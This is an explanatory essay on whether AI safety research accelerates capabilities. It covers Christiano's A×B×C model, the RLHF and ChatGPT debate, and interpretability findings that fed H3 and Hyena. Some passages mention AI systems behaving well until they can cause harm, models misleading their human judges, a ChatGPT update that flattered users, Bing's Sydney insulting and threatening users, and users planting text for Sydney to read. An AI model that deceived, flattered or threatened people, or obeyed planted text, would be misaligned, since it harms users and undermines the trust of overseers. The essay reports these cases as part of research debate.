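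Defenders of a rule to minimize capabilities externalities agree that the underlying goal is to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, but they don't trust researchers to estimate that balance case by case. Companies reward capabilities work, competitors are always close behind, and researchers can easily persuade themselves that a lucrative project is good for safety. The rule makes that kind of self-persuasion harder. The size of its downside depends on X, which needs a separate estimate.

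### The A × B × C model

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argued that people who see a serious risk of catastrophe from AI should need overwhelming evidence before they speed it up. Conjecture is an AI safety company, and it was mainly attacking deliberate capabilities work by people concerned about safety. In the discussion under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a comment that is evidently Christiano's asked for numbers and supplied a simple model of the incidental effects. It has three quantities:

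- A is the number of researchers working on existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or something similarly permanent) as a share of all AI researchers. Christiano put it at 1% or 10%, depending on the definition.
- B is how much those researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore externalities, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. His guess was 10%.
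- C is the harm from bringing capabilities forward by a month, divided by the benefit of bringing safety research forward by a month. He guessed 10.

C is larger than 1 because safety research isn't the only useful preparation for powerful AI. If AI arrives a month sooner, everyone preparing for it loses a month, and safety researchers may be only one of ten equally important groups. Christiano thought C had been much lower when few others were preparing, and expected it to rise as the rest of the world began to respond.

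The model follows from comparing a year of harm with a year of benefit. If the safety researchers all switched to capabilities, they would add about A years of progress in a year, assuming that they were as productive as everyone else. By doing safety research they add only A × B years. Each of those years does as much harm as C years of safety progress do good. Over the same period the field makes one year of safety progress, so

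harm ÷ benefit = A × B × C.

If A is 1%, a year of safety research brings capabilities forward by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 years, or about nine hours. If C is 10, that cancels less than four days of safety progress, or 1% of the year's benefit. If A is 10% and C is still 10, the research brings capabilities forward by about three and a half days, which cancels 10% of the year's benefit.

Safety research breaks even when A × B × C = 1, or B = 1/(A × C). The table adds a lower value of A and a higher value of C to Christiano's figures.

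| Safety share (A) | Harm as a share of benefit, if B = 10% and C = 10 | Break-even B, if C = 10 | Break-even B, if C = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.3% | 33 | 11 |
| 1% | 1% | 10 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 | 0.33 |

The 0.3% comes from *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, which accepted a generous count of 300 full-time technical safety researchers and guessed that at least 100,000 people were doing AI research. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The count is old, from a time when about seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff, just under 2%, worked on its scalable alignment team. OpenAI's percentage may be more useful than the 0.3%, since many of the 100,000 probably had little influence on the most capable models. Counting only people with more influence on those models would raise A, and with it the estimated harm.

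Christiano thinks most corrections to the model would lower its estimate of the harm. In the model, safety research is only a tenth of all useful preparation, but capabilities research is the only thing that brings powerful AI closer. Faster chips, experience with products and the training of new engineers also contribute, and he would attribute less than 30% of the progress to capabilities research. That lowers the range from 1–10% to about 0.3–3%, and his own estimate is around 1%.

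He reached a similar answer elsewhere with a slightly different argument. If 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, he would expect them to speed up overall progress by less than 1%. An extra 10% of researchers working directly on capabilities would probably speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers duplicate one another's work and computing power is limited. If safety researchers have a tenth of that effect, they speed up progress by 0.3%.

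In the model, X equals A × C, because the safety field is smaller and a unit of labour therefore moves it 1/A times as far as the same labour moves capabilities. On Christiano's numbers, X is between 0.1 and 1, far below the 9 at which P would become the better project. He adds that refusing to work on whole topics would do more damage than those topics' share of the field suggests.

### How large is B?

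People disagree most about B. Christiano's impression was that others in AI safety put it at around 1, and at around 10 for good alignment work. If B is 1, the harm is 10% to 100% of the benefit, which he agrees would be worth thinking about. If B is 10, the harm is at least as large as the benefit.

A value of 10 means that safety researchers speed up capabilities ten times as much by accident as they would if they tried, which is a strong claim. This could happen if they think about problems that capabilities researchers ignore, and some people believe that the most valuable new ideas in AI come disproportionately from the safety community. Christiano agrees that safety researchers have many ideas more interesting than making models bigger, but thinks that most of them have made little difference to progress. Capabilities researchers have plenty of clever ideas too, and in his view the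 field's persistent mistake has been to value cleverness over paying for larger models.

Christiano does think that safety-minded people may have accelerated AI by correcting this mistake sooner than others would have, especially through OpenAI's training of GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020. But the people involved expected GPT-3 to be a big advance in capabilities and built it on purpose, so it was not a side effect of safety research. Christiano regards deliberate acceleration for the sake of safety as a much bigger issue than such side effects. He thought that OpenAI was probably net bad for existential safety. He guessed that Anthropic's expected impact was good, but he was uneasy enough about its plan that he wouldn't have pursued it himself.

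B may be higher for the increasingly popular work on improving the capabilities that AI systems would need to do safety research themselves. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* points out that safety research and ordinary AI research may have many of the same bottlenecks. Current systems are bad at messy conceptual reasoning, and unreliable when nobody can check the answer. A system without these weaknesses would presumably help anyone trying to build a stronger model. B could easily be close to 1 for such work, since it improves capabilities directly and differs from ordinary AI research only in its purpose.

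### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that safety research makes AI safer. Christiano suspects that many people who call a project net negative really think that it doesn't work, in which case it would be a waste of time even without side effects. If only half of the research helps, the harm rises from 1–10% of the benefit to 2–20%, which wouldn't by itself make the field net negative.

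But useless safety research may also have a high B, because some of it is capabilities research labelled as safety. Ren and colleagues found that about half of common safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. Suppose, as a pessimistic guess, that half of all safety research has no safety benefit and a B of 1, while the other half is as Christiano describes. The average B would then be 0.55, and the benefit would fall by half. If A is 1%, the harm would be 11% of the benefit. If A is 10%, it would be 110%, making the field as a whole net negative even though half of it does ten times as much good as harm.

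The model also assumes that every researcher contributes equally, however many there are. If the next safety researcher adds only a quarter as much safety as the average one but does the same harm, her ratio of harm to benefit is four times the average, or 4–40%. Crowding in capabilities research lowers the ratio, because an extra researcher speeds up AI less than the average one does. Christiano estimates that 10% more researchers would add only 3% more progress. The model implies that the ratio is lowest when few people do safety research. If safety researchers grew from 1% to 10% of all researchers, the ratio would be ten times higher, because each would add a smaller fraction to progress in safety while speeding up AI as much as before. C might fall at the same time, though, since safety research would be a larger part of the world's preparation.

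Rare, large effects are a more serious problem. A × B is only an estimate of the total acceleration, and it would miss these effects if B were based on typical projects. With C at 10, safety research breaks even if a decade of it brings AI forward by a year. On Christiano's figures, the acceleration over a decade would be between four days and five weeks. But a single result that brought AI forward by a year would cancel the decade's entire benefit, however harmless the other results were. Even a 10% chance of such a result would cancel a tenth of the expected benefit. So people who worry about particular breakthroughs may have the arithmetic right, but they need to argue that nobody else would have found the same thing for a long time.

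### Do small accelerations grow?

Conjecture thinks that even small advances can have large consequences because progress compounds. For example, an insight that attracts $2 billion of extra investment, growing at 20% a year, will have added over $12 billion after ten years. Conjecture also warned that alignment researchers' contributions to AI progress would add up if each researcher dismissed their own as small.

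The A × B × C model already covers the second point, since A counts every safety researcher. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who has worked at DeepMind, disputed the first point. He argued that if capabilities grow exponentially, compounding doesn't change how much time an advance saves, which is however long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. Suppose total investment is $100 billion and also grows by 20% a year. The extra $2 billion is 2% of the total now, and the extra $12 billion after ten years is still 2%. Investment reaches any given level about 40 days sooner, whether it would have reached that level next year or next decade. Shah also noted that the "small" advance in Conjecture's graph removed between a third and a half of the time left before catastrophe, so it matched all the progress everyone else would make in that time.

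Compounding matters more if progress is faster than exponential. Suppose each doubling of capabilities takes half as long as the one before, so that the doublings converge on a final date. A 5% improvement ten years before that date brings it forward by nearly six months, while the same improvement two years before brings it forward by only about five weeks. This fits Shah's rule, because the field was moving more slowly at the earlier point and would have needed nearly six months to make the improvement anyway. An early safety result could therefore do much more harm than a late one of the same size, but nobody knows which kind of growth to assume.

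The two sides also disagreed about chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning step by step so that it does better on problems such as mathematics. Conjecture said that a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew the trick for a few years before it became widely known, and that this delay drastically slowed progress. Christiano replied that the trick became popular around the time models were good enough to benefit from it, that people inside AI companies had discussed it many times, and that the delay had almost no effect on timelines. If he is right, keeping an insight quiet may achieve very little when the insight is obvious and models can't yet benefit from it.

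### Time now and time later

If safety research speeds up AI, slower progress later may offset part of the speedup. Christiano argues that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later because it reduces the "overhang", the gap between what AI could already do and what people have got it to do. When people eventually notice such a gap, they close it quickly, and the sudden jump may be more dangerous than gradual progress.

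Christiano gave a numerical example in the discussion under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. If AI's apparent abilities arrive a year early, powerful AI might arrive only half a year early, because making chips, training people and building products also take time. The world loses a year now and gets half a year back later, so the two cancel out if a later year is worth twice as much as a year now. Christiano thinks later time is much more valuable, since researchers will have more dangerous systems to study and governments will be paying more attention. He estimated that most of the safety community's work in 2023 was worth less than a tenth as much as work done closer to a catastrophe would be.

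Christiano still thought that faster progress had probably become net negative around the time of GPT-3. The argument also gets weaker as dangerous AI gets closer, because less time remains for a later slowdown to offset the earlier speedup. A commenter from AI Impacts, a group that studies trends in technology, questioned whether that slowdown happens. In the group's preliminary, unpublished data on AI and other technologies, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the rate of progress afterwards. The commenter warned that the data were limited and the statistics not rigorous, and still guessed that Christiano was right.

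### Work that takes time rather than people

All these calculations treat months of safety progress as interchangeable, which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks is a mistake. He argues that some alignment work is serial, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before, so adding people can't speed it up much. He thinks capabilities research can be divided more easily among many people.

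He illustrates this with a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people work on in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it forward by two years makes success impossible, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work. A researcher who claims two units of alignment progress for each unit of capabilities progress may therefore be speeding up the parallel work while using up time that the 25-year pieces need.

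Soares thinks that observing how current models behave is mostly parallel work, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial. He compares finding these concepts to Einstein's work on general relativity, which took one person years of thought, and to fields in which a new generation had to grow up with the old ideas before it could replace them. He is therefore more favourable to theoretical research, even when it might improve capabilities. But he admits that if unusual research shortens timelines at all, it is more likely to shorten them by a lot, and he advises researchers of both kinds to be careful about what they publish. He mainly criticises people at AI companies who advance capabilities and justify it by saying that they also help with alignment.

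Christiano disagrees, saying that Soares gives no real evidence or argument that alignment is serial in this way. The historical examples show that some scientific problems needed long periods of thought, but not that alignment is one of them. Others have objected that researchers can't do much to align a system before they have something like it to study. If so, some of the serial work can't start until capabilities have advanced, and the important period is between the first useful models and the first dangerous ones. Soares expects that period to last a few years at most.

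Even in Soares's toy model, the damage depends on when AGI would otherwise arrive. If AGI is 40 years away, losing two years still leaves enough time for the 25 years of serial work. If it is ten years away, nobody could have finished that work anyway. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 45 years from now. The chance of having 25 years is then 50%, and bringing AGI forward by two years reduces it to 45%. Most research projects would have to do a great deal of good to make up for that. But bringing AGI forward by nine hours, as a year of safety research does on Christiano's lower figures, reduces the chance by only 0.0025 percentage points. Soares's argument is therefore strongest against work that brings AGI forward by months or years, and whether ordinary safety research does that still depends on B.

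## Did training models on human feedback do more harm than good?

People who think alignment research has backfired often point to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers worried about AI risk developed it, OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, and ChatGPT set off a surge of investment in AI. Whether RLHF did more harm than good depends on how much of that investment would have happened without it, and on what alignment research gained from having it early.

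### The three steps

GPT-3 learned to predict the next word on web pages, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. OpenAI's alignment team turned it into an assistant, InstructGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to users' requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 requests. This is supervised fine-tuning, or imitation learning.
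2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 requests. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score that predicts how much people will like it.
3. The assistant answered about 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the assistant so that it earned higher scores.

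The reward model learns from pairs of answers, and a ranking of nine answers supplies 36 pairs. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%.

No person rates the answers in the third step, so the assistant could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. To limit this, OpenAI subtracted a penalty of β × log(p_new / p_old) from each score, where p_new is the assistant's current probability of giving that answer, p_old is its probability after the first step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The assistant can therefore move far from its earlier behaviour only where the reward model gives a high score.

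Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size to GPT-3's own. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it was no less biased, and when users asked for toxic text, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did because it was better at following instructions.

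The whole procedure used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, RLHF had improved helpfulness more than making the model a hundred times larger. This is good news for anyone who wants companies to pay for alignment, but it also means that alignment researchers had found a very cheap way to improve a product. The check on general capabilities that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend might have missed this improvement, because InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, even after OpenAI had recovered most of the lost performance.

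### From backflips to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano first wrote about this approach in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to judge a system's actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and to train it on those judgements. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an action, and because a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to intervene. But most of the researchers he talked to took little interest in these deeper problems because they had a more mundane objection, that human judgements cost too much. He worked on RLHF partly to remove that objection.

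In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained systems on human feedback by showing people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asking which was better. The system needed feedback on less than 1% of its actions. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human judgements, although it wasn't clear how anyone could have written a formula that rewarded backflips.

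Christiano wanted to move on to language models, but a prototype in mid-2017 didn't look promising. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team in 2018. He hoped to go beyond RLHF to debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reported that only 5,000 comparisons were needed to teach a model to continue a text in a given style. The results for summarisation were less reassuring. Models trained on 60,000 comparisons copied whole sentences from the original, and may have scored well because the contractors judged summaries by simple rules of thumb.

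Some of the team then began applying the method to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT. In late November 2022, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, an RLHF-trained model for software developers. A few days later it released ChatGPT, which anyone could use for free. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano (2023) defended his 2017 to 2020 work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published in January. He argued that researchers can't easily make progress on hard alignment problems until somebody has implemented the basic solutions. Before RLHF is built, a researcher who says that it will eventually fail can offer only an argument, and most audiences will reply that existing models have plenty of simpler faults. Once it exists, people can look for the failure. He also thought that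 much of the earlier alignment work dealt with problems that RLHF solves, so building RLHF showed which problems were left.

Debate and several other proposals for supervising more capable systems also share components with RLHF, particularly a reward model that learns from expensive human judgements. Christiano thought building RLHF gave researchers practice at turning theory into working systems, which would be useful even if future methods were quite different. If alignment researchers avoided everything that made AI more useful, they might do no engineering at all.

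On the harm, he wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation learning worked nearly as well and companies could fix obvious faults in cruder ways. RLHF would matter more as AI improved, but it would also become increasingly certain that someone else would have built it. He also thought it generally unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones.

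Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would have added to the overhang of unused AI abilities. People would have underestimated AI for longer and spent less on it. When they discovered their mistake, they could have increased spending very quickly. Christiano would much rather that training runs for AI powerful enough to transform society cost $10 billion than $1 billion, presumably because a company already spending $10 billion has less room for a sudden tenfold increase. He thought the rush to catch up would cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

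A commenter replied that it would be even better if people collectively decided not to rush at either stage. This is true, but researchers would not have brought about that decision by declining to build RLHF. A bigger problem is that the size of the offset is very uncertain. If the missing year of investment never fully returned, because investors lost interest or governments acted in the meantime, avoiding RLHF would have gained more time than Christiano assumes. Even a large offset wouldn't mean that RLHF made AI safer, because it would cancel at most a large part of whatever harm the speedup did.

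Some critics also worried that RLHF hides faults instead of removing them. A reward model can only teach an assistant to do what looks good to people, which may still be bad. Christiano answered that researchers who want to study the faults can still train models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak supervisors. He thought RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading the people who judge it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The episode supports both sides, since training on approval helped cause the fault but also made it visible while the stakes were low.

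Christiano accepted that the defence would fail if training on human judgements were a dead end, because most of the benefits would be imaginary. He also said that not all work on RLHF is good for safety, and that each project needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure.

In a footnote he added much later, he guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had perhaps put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, though not among the top ten. He estimated that it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. These estimates include his work on training language models, which was not safety research in the same sense, and exclude what other people did with RLHF after he left.

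### What was ChatGPT worth?

Christiano published his defence on LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, found it baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and that most of this effect was due to RLHF.

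He added that no other capabilities-focused laboratory except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, had set up RLHF in the year and a half between the two models. The gap was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. DeepMind published a paper on Sparrow, an RLHF-trained chatbot, two months before ChatGPT, but Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI, co-wrote the paper. Sparrow is therefore weak evidence that people unconnected with the original work would have done the same.

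Christiano thought Habryka had the causes wrong. ChatGPT was a conversational product that the public could easily try, while GPT-3 had mainly been a tool for developers, and the underlying model had improved considerably. He argued that most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. (OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT.) He also complained that if Habryka gave every cause this much weight, including Google's decisions, Microsoft's money and the invention of the underlying technology, the effects would add up to far more than the change they were supposed to explain.

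When asked for the total, Habryka estimated that worldwide AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, including what large technology companies spent internally. He guessed that it could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that half of that variation depended on how well AI products did. Product success could therefore account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and the $10 billion he attributed to ChatGPT was 8% to 20% of that. This share seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product in years.

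Much of the disagreement then disappeared, because Christiano hadn't realised Habryka was defining investment so broadly. An extra $10 billion on top of $200 billion to $500 billion is an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano was "probably happy to agree" with that. He estimated that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Including ChatGPT's other effects, he estimated that its release brought AGI forward by one to four weeks.

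Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. Habryka added more for the chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, and he worried that regulation would be harder to pass with Microsoft and Google both committed to AI. Another commenter suspected it would be easier, since large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller rivals, and a shock like ChatGPT might make the public want regulation.

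A third commenter doubted the investment total, arguing that if four large companies each spent $50 billion on AI in a year, each would need to find work for some 55,000 people. The commenter thought about $50 billion between them was more plausible. A much smaller total doesn't clearly help Christiano, because either ChatGPT brought in less than $10 billion or the $10 billion was a much larger share of the total.

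### Would imitation have worked as well?

The estimates of 1 to 4 and 8 to 16 weeks are for the effect of ChatGPT's release. Only part of that effect is due to RLHF, and how much depends on how good ChatGPT would have been without it. Christiano expected that OpenAI could have achieved a very similar effect by training a model to imitate good conversations. Habryka thought that writing enough of these conversations would have been much harder, and that RLHF gave OpenAI finer control, especially over offensive remarks, which had ruined earlier chatbots.

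Two models that OpenAI offered to developers provide some evidence. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate contractors' answers and the model answers that reviewers had rated most highly, while text-davinci-003 also went through reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between the two. A commenter who had tried to hold convincing conversations with both 002 and ChatGPT thought ChatGPT was much better.

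Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF. OpenAI may have trained 003 on better data, and ChatGPT appeared to remember more of a conversation. OpenAI had also used human ratings to train 002, so 002 doesn't show what a company would have produced without any human feedback.

The InstructGPT experiments offer a cleaner comparison because both versions started from the same model. Contractors preferred the RLHF version to the one trained only by imitation about 73% of the time. "Nearly as well" therefore seems to overstate imitation's performance slightly, though preference rates don't measure how much better the answers were or whether anyone would have paid for the difference.

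Habryka found stronger support in February 2023, when Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, code-named Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the best available substitute for RLHF had produced a chatbot that no company could sell, and RLHF was what made such a product viable.

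This depends on a guess about Microsoft's methods. Another commenter noted that Sydney often repeated itself, which other models trained by imitation didn't do, so Microsoft may have trained it badly. Sydney could also read web pages, and users planted text for it to find. Microsoft later confirmed that Bing ran on GPT-4, so the underlying model was different too.

Still, the two pieces of evidence are compatible. Comparisons of 002 and 003 mostly measure the quality of answers to ordinary questions, while Sydney became notorious for its worst answers to people trying to provoke it. One commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does much more to prevent bad ones. A large company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a lot about the bad ones. If that guess is right, RLHF mattered more to ChatGPT's success than average quality suggests, and Christiano underestimated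 its commercial value. Even then, someone else might still have found RLHF.

### Early or late

If others would have built RLHF anyway, as Christiano claimed, then his work did less harm but also less good. One commenter argued that his contribution was roughly neutral if others would have done the work, and harmful if they wouldn't have, because of its effect on capabilities. Habryka similarly objected that people who worked on RLHF could hardly excuse the harm by saying it would have happened without them, since he remembered them telling him that it probably wouldn't.

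Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to build RLHF eventually, and that most scientific work matters because it makes things happen sooner. The second half of the dilemma also fails as stated, because work with a harmful side effect is harmful overall only if the harm outweighs the benefits.

The benefit and harm also depend on when companies would have developed RLHF without the alignment researchers. If companies would have developed it in 2021, just in time for the first popular chatbots, then building it in 2017 gave safety researchers four extra years with it and gave companies almost nothing. If companies would have taken until the end of 2023, safety researchers gained more than six years, but companies also got a working chatbot about a year early. Christiano believed something close to the first case. He said that his team worked on RLHF before it was a big deal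 commercially, and that others would have done it when it was.

The argument's weak point is the value of those early years. Christiano said the most compelling argument against RLHF's impact was that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on models as weak as GPT-3. He had expected debate and related methods to start giving interesting results on one of GPT-3's smaller versions, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could have worked on something better suited to small models and taken up RLHF when companies developed it. By his own account, then, the fact that companies would have developed RLHF anyway reduced the benefit of the early work more than he had expected in 2017.

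Other people had also been working on the idea for years. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues said their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work published in 2012 and 2014, and described scaling it up to modern systems as their main contribution. The description of the Dwarkesh Podcast's October 2023 interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, nonetheless lists the question of whether he regrets "inventing RLHF". The earlier work makes it more likely that somebody else would have developed the method, though it doesn't show when.

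RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers replace some human judgements with those of other AI models. They also rely heavily on reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs code a model has written. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used mostly automatic checks to teach its R1 model to reason, and kept reward models based on preferences to make it helpful and harmless. Automatic checks reward correct answers directly, so the recent gains in mathematics and programming owe less to human preferences than ChatGPT did. But RLHF probably gave companies useful early experience of applying reinforcement learning to large language models, and none of the 2023 estimates counted this experience separately.

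A rough comparison of harm and benefit needs two more numbers. The first is the share of ChatGPT's effect that came from RLHF. Habryka put it at 50% or more. Christiano thought imitation would have done almost as well, so 10% is a reasonable stand-in for his view. The second is how much safety progress is needed to offset a given speedup. Christiano has elsewhere guessed a ratio of ten to one.

| Speedup from ChatGPT | RLHF's share | Speedup from RLHF | Safety progress needed to offset it |
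|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10% | less than a day | 1 week |
| 4 weeks | 10% | 3 days | 4 weeks |
| 8 weeks | 50% | 4 weeks | 40 weeks |
| 16 weeks | 50% | 8 weeks | 80 weeks |

By Christiano's figures, RLHF did more good than harm if it brought all safety research forward by a month, which seems likely even though the early follow-up work disappointed him. By Habryka's figures, it needed to bring the research forward by nine months to a year and a half, which is much harder to believe because companies would probably have developed the method within a few years anyway. Both sets of figures may overstate the harm, because Christiano thinks the ratio was much lower when few people outside the field were preparing for powerful AI. At a ratio of three to one, Habryka's figures would require 12 to 24 weeks.

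## Should interpretability findings be published if they could improve AI systems?

Interpretability research mostly produces knowledge about how trained models work, whereas RLHF was a technique that OpenAI could build straight into a product. The side effects of an interpretability finding therefore depend on who learns about it and what they do with it. Researchers can publish a finding, share it with a few colleagues or keep it to themselves, and people who worry about AI risk disagree about which is best.

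In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023) begin with a strong case for publishing work that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model. Alignment is probably hard enough to need many people building on each other's results. Newcomers can't learn from documents that circulate privately, outside readers catch mistakes, and academics need publications to keep their jobs. Publishing is therefore good unless a finding helps capabilities more than it helps alignment, which is often hard to predict.

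### Three routes from understanding to capabilities

Interpretability research would improve AI systems most directly if a finding itself made a model better, for example if a change meant to make a network easier to interpret also made it more accurate. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no such case in 2023. The closest was SoLU, a change to a network's design that made it somewhat easier to interpret with almost no loss in performance.

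Interpretability findings can also give other researchers ideas for new model designs. Two papers on such designs cited Anthropic's work on "induction heads" as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed this to Hobbhahn and Chan.

Finally, interpretability findings could improve AI systems by giving developers better tools. A developer who can check whether a model has learned a particular concept, or find the part of the model that produces some behaviour, can correct its training with less trial and error. This effect is probably the hardest for outsiders to see, since engineers who save time this way have little reason to write a paper about it.

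Hobbhahn and Chan thought that, apart from the two papers, work on interpreting particular networks had been responsible for "very few capability gains". They thought most advances in AI had come from high-level ideas and a lot of trial and error. But they warned that interpretability might simply have been too far behind the best models to be useful to anyone.

### Induction heads

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all of them use a design called the transformer, whose central component is attention. At each token, an attention head copies information from the earlier tokens it scores as relevant.

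Anthropic researchers found two attention heads that work together to continue a pattern. Suppose a novel mentions "Mrs Dalloway" and, a page later, "Mrs" appears again. The first head has already added information to each token about the token before it, so "Dalloway" is marked as following "Mrs". The second, the induction head, attends to the token with that mark and makes the model more likely to predict "Dalloway" next. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

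Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning, a model's ability to use what it has read so far to predict what follows. They measured this ability by comparing a model's error on the 500th token of a text with its error on the 50th. They studied 34 transformers during training, and those with more than one layer gained most of the ability in a short period early in training, as the induction heads formed. When they changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement happened at that time instead. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the ability.

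Olsson and colleagues called the evidence preliminary and indirect. It was strong for small models made only of attention layers but correlational for large ones. They were interested partly for safety reasons, since if in-context learning can appear abruptly during training, a dangerous ability might too.

### H3 and Hyena

Attention is expensive because it compares each token with every earlier one. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons, and one of 2,000 tokens needs about 2 million. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size. For each token they compute

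xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ and yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ,

where u is the input, x the summary, y the output, and A, B, C and D are matrices. Generating the next token costs the same however long the text is. In 2022, though, these models were much worse than transformers at language.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) investigated why, using two toy tasks. It justified the choice by citing the argument that the ability to solve such tasks accounts for most in-context learning in transformers. In one, a model reads a string of letters containing a special marker, and when the marker reappears it has to give the letter that followed it the first time. In the other, called associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2".

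| Model | Marker task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% |
| Gated State Spaces (earlier state space model) | 6.8% | 78% |
| S4D (earlier state space model) | 35.6% | 86% |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100% | 100% |

From the failures of the earlier models, Fu and colleagues inferred that they lacked two abilities: holding on to a token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens with each other. H3, their new layer, supplies both. Its output is

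Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V),

where Q, K and V are three transformed copies of the input and ⊙ means multiplying them entry by entry. To remember that "a" goes with "2", the shift part keeps track of the previous token, and the first multiplication lets "2" through only if that token was "a". The diagonal part then stores the "2", and the second multiplication releases it when "a" comes round again.

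The improvement carried over to ordinary web text. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. H3 scored 21.0, compared with 24.0 and 24.9 for the two earlier state space models and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the transformer with 19.6. Fu and colleagues built hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and reported that these hybrids generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

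Two months later, an overlapping group introduced Hyena in *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023), extending H3's alternation of multiplication and long-range memory. They chose their design tasks from a set "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and cited the induction-heads paper as evidence that attention uses only a small part of its computation-heavy mechanism. With 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity using 20% less computation.

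Both papers therefore did draw on interpretability, and said so.

### What became of them

Within a year, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models under the same conditions and reported in *Zoology* that H3, Hyena and similar designs still performed worse than attention-based models. About 82% of the gap came from failures to recall information from earlier in the text. A transformer with 70 million parameters was better at such recall than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

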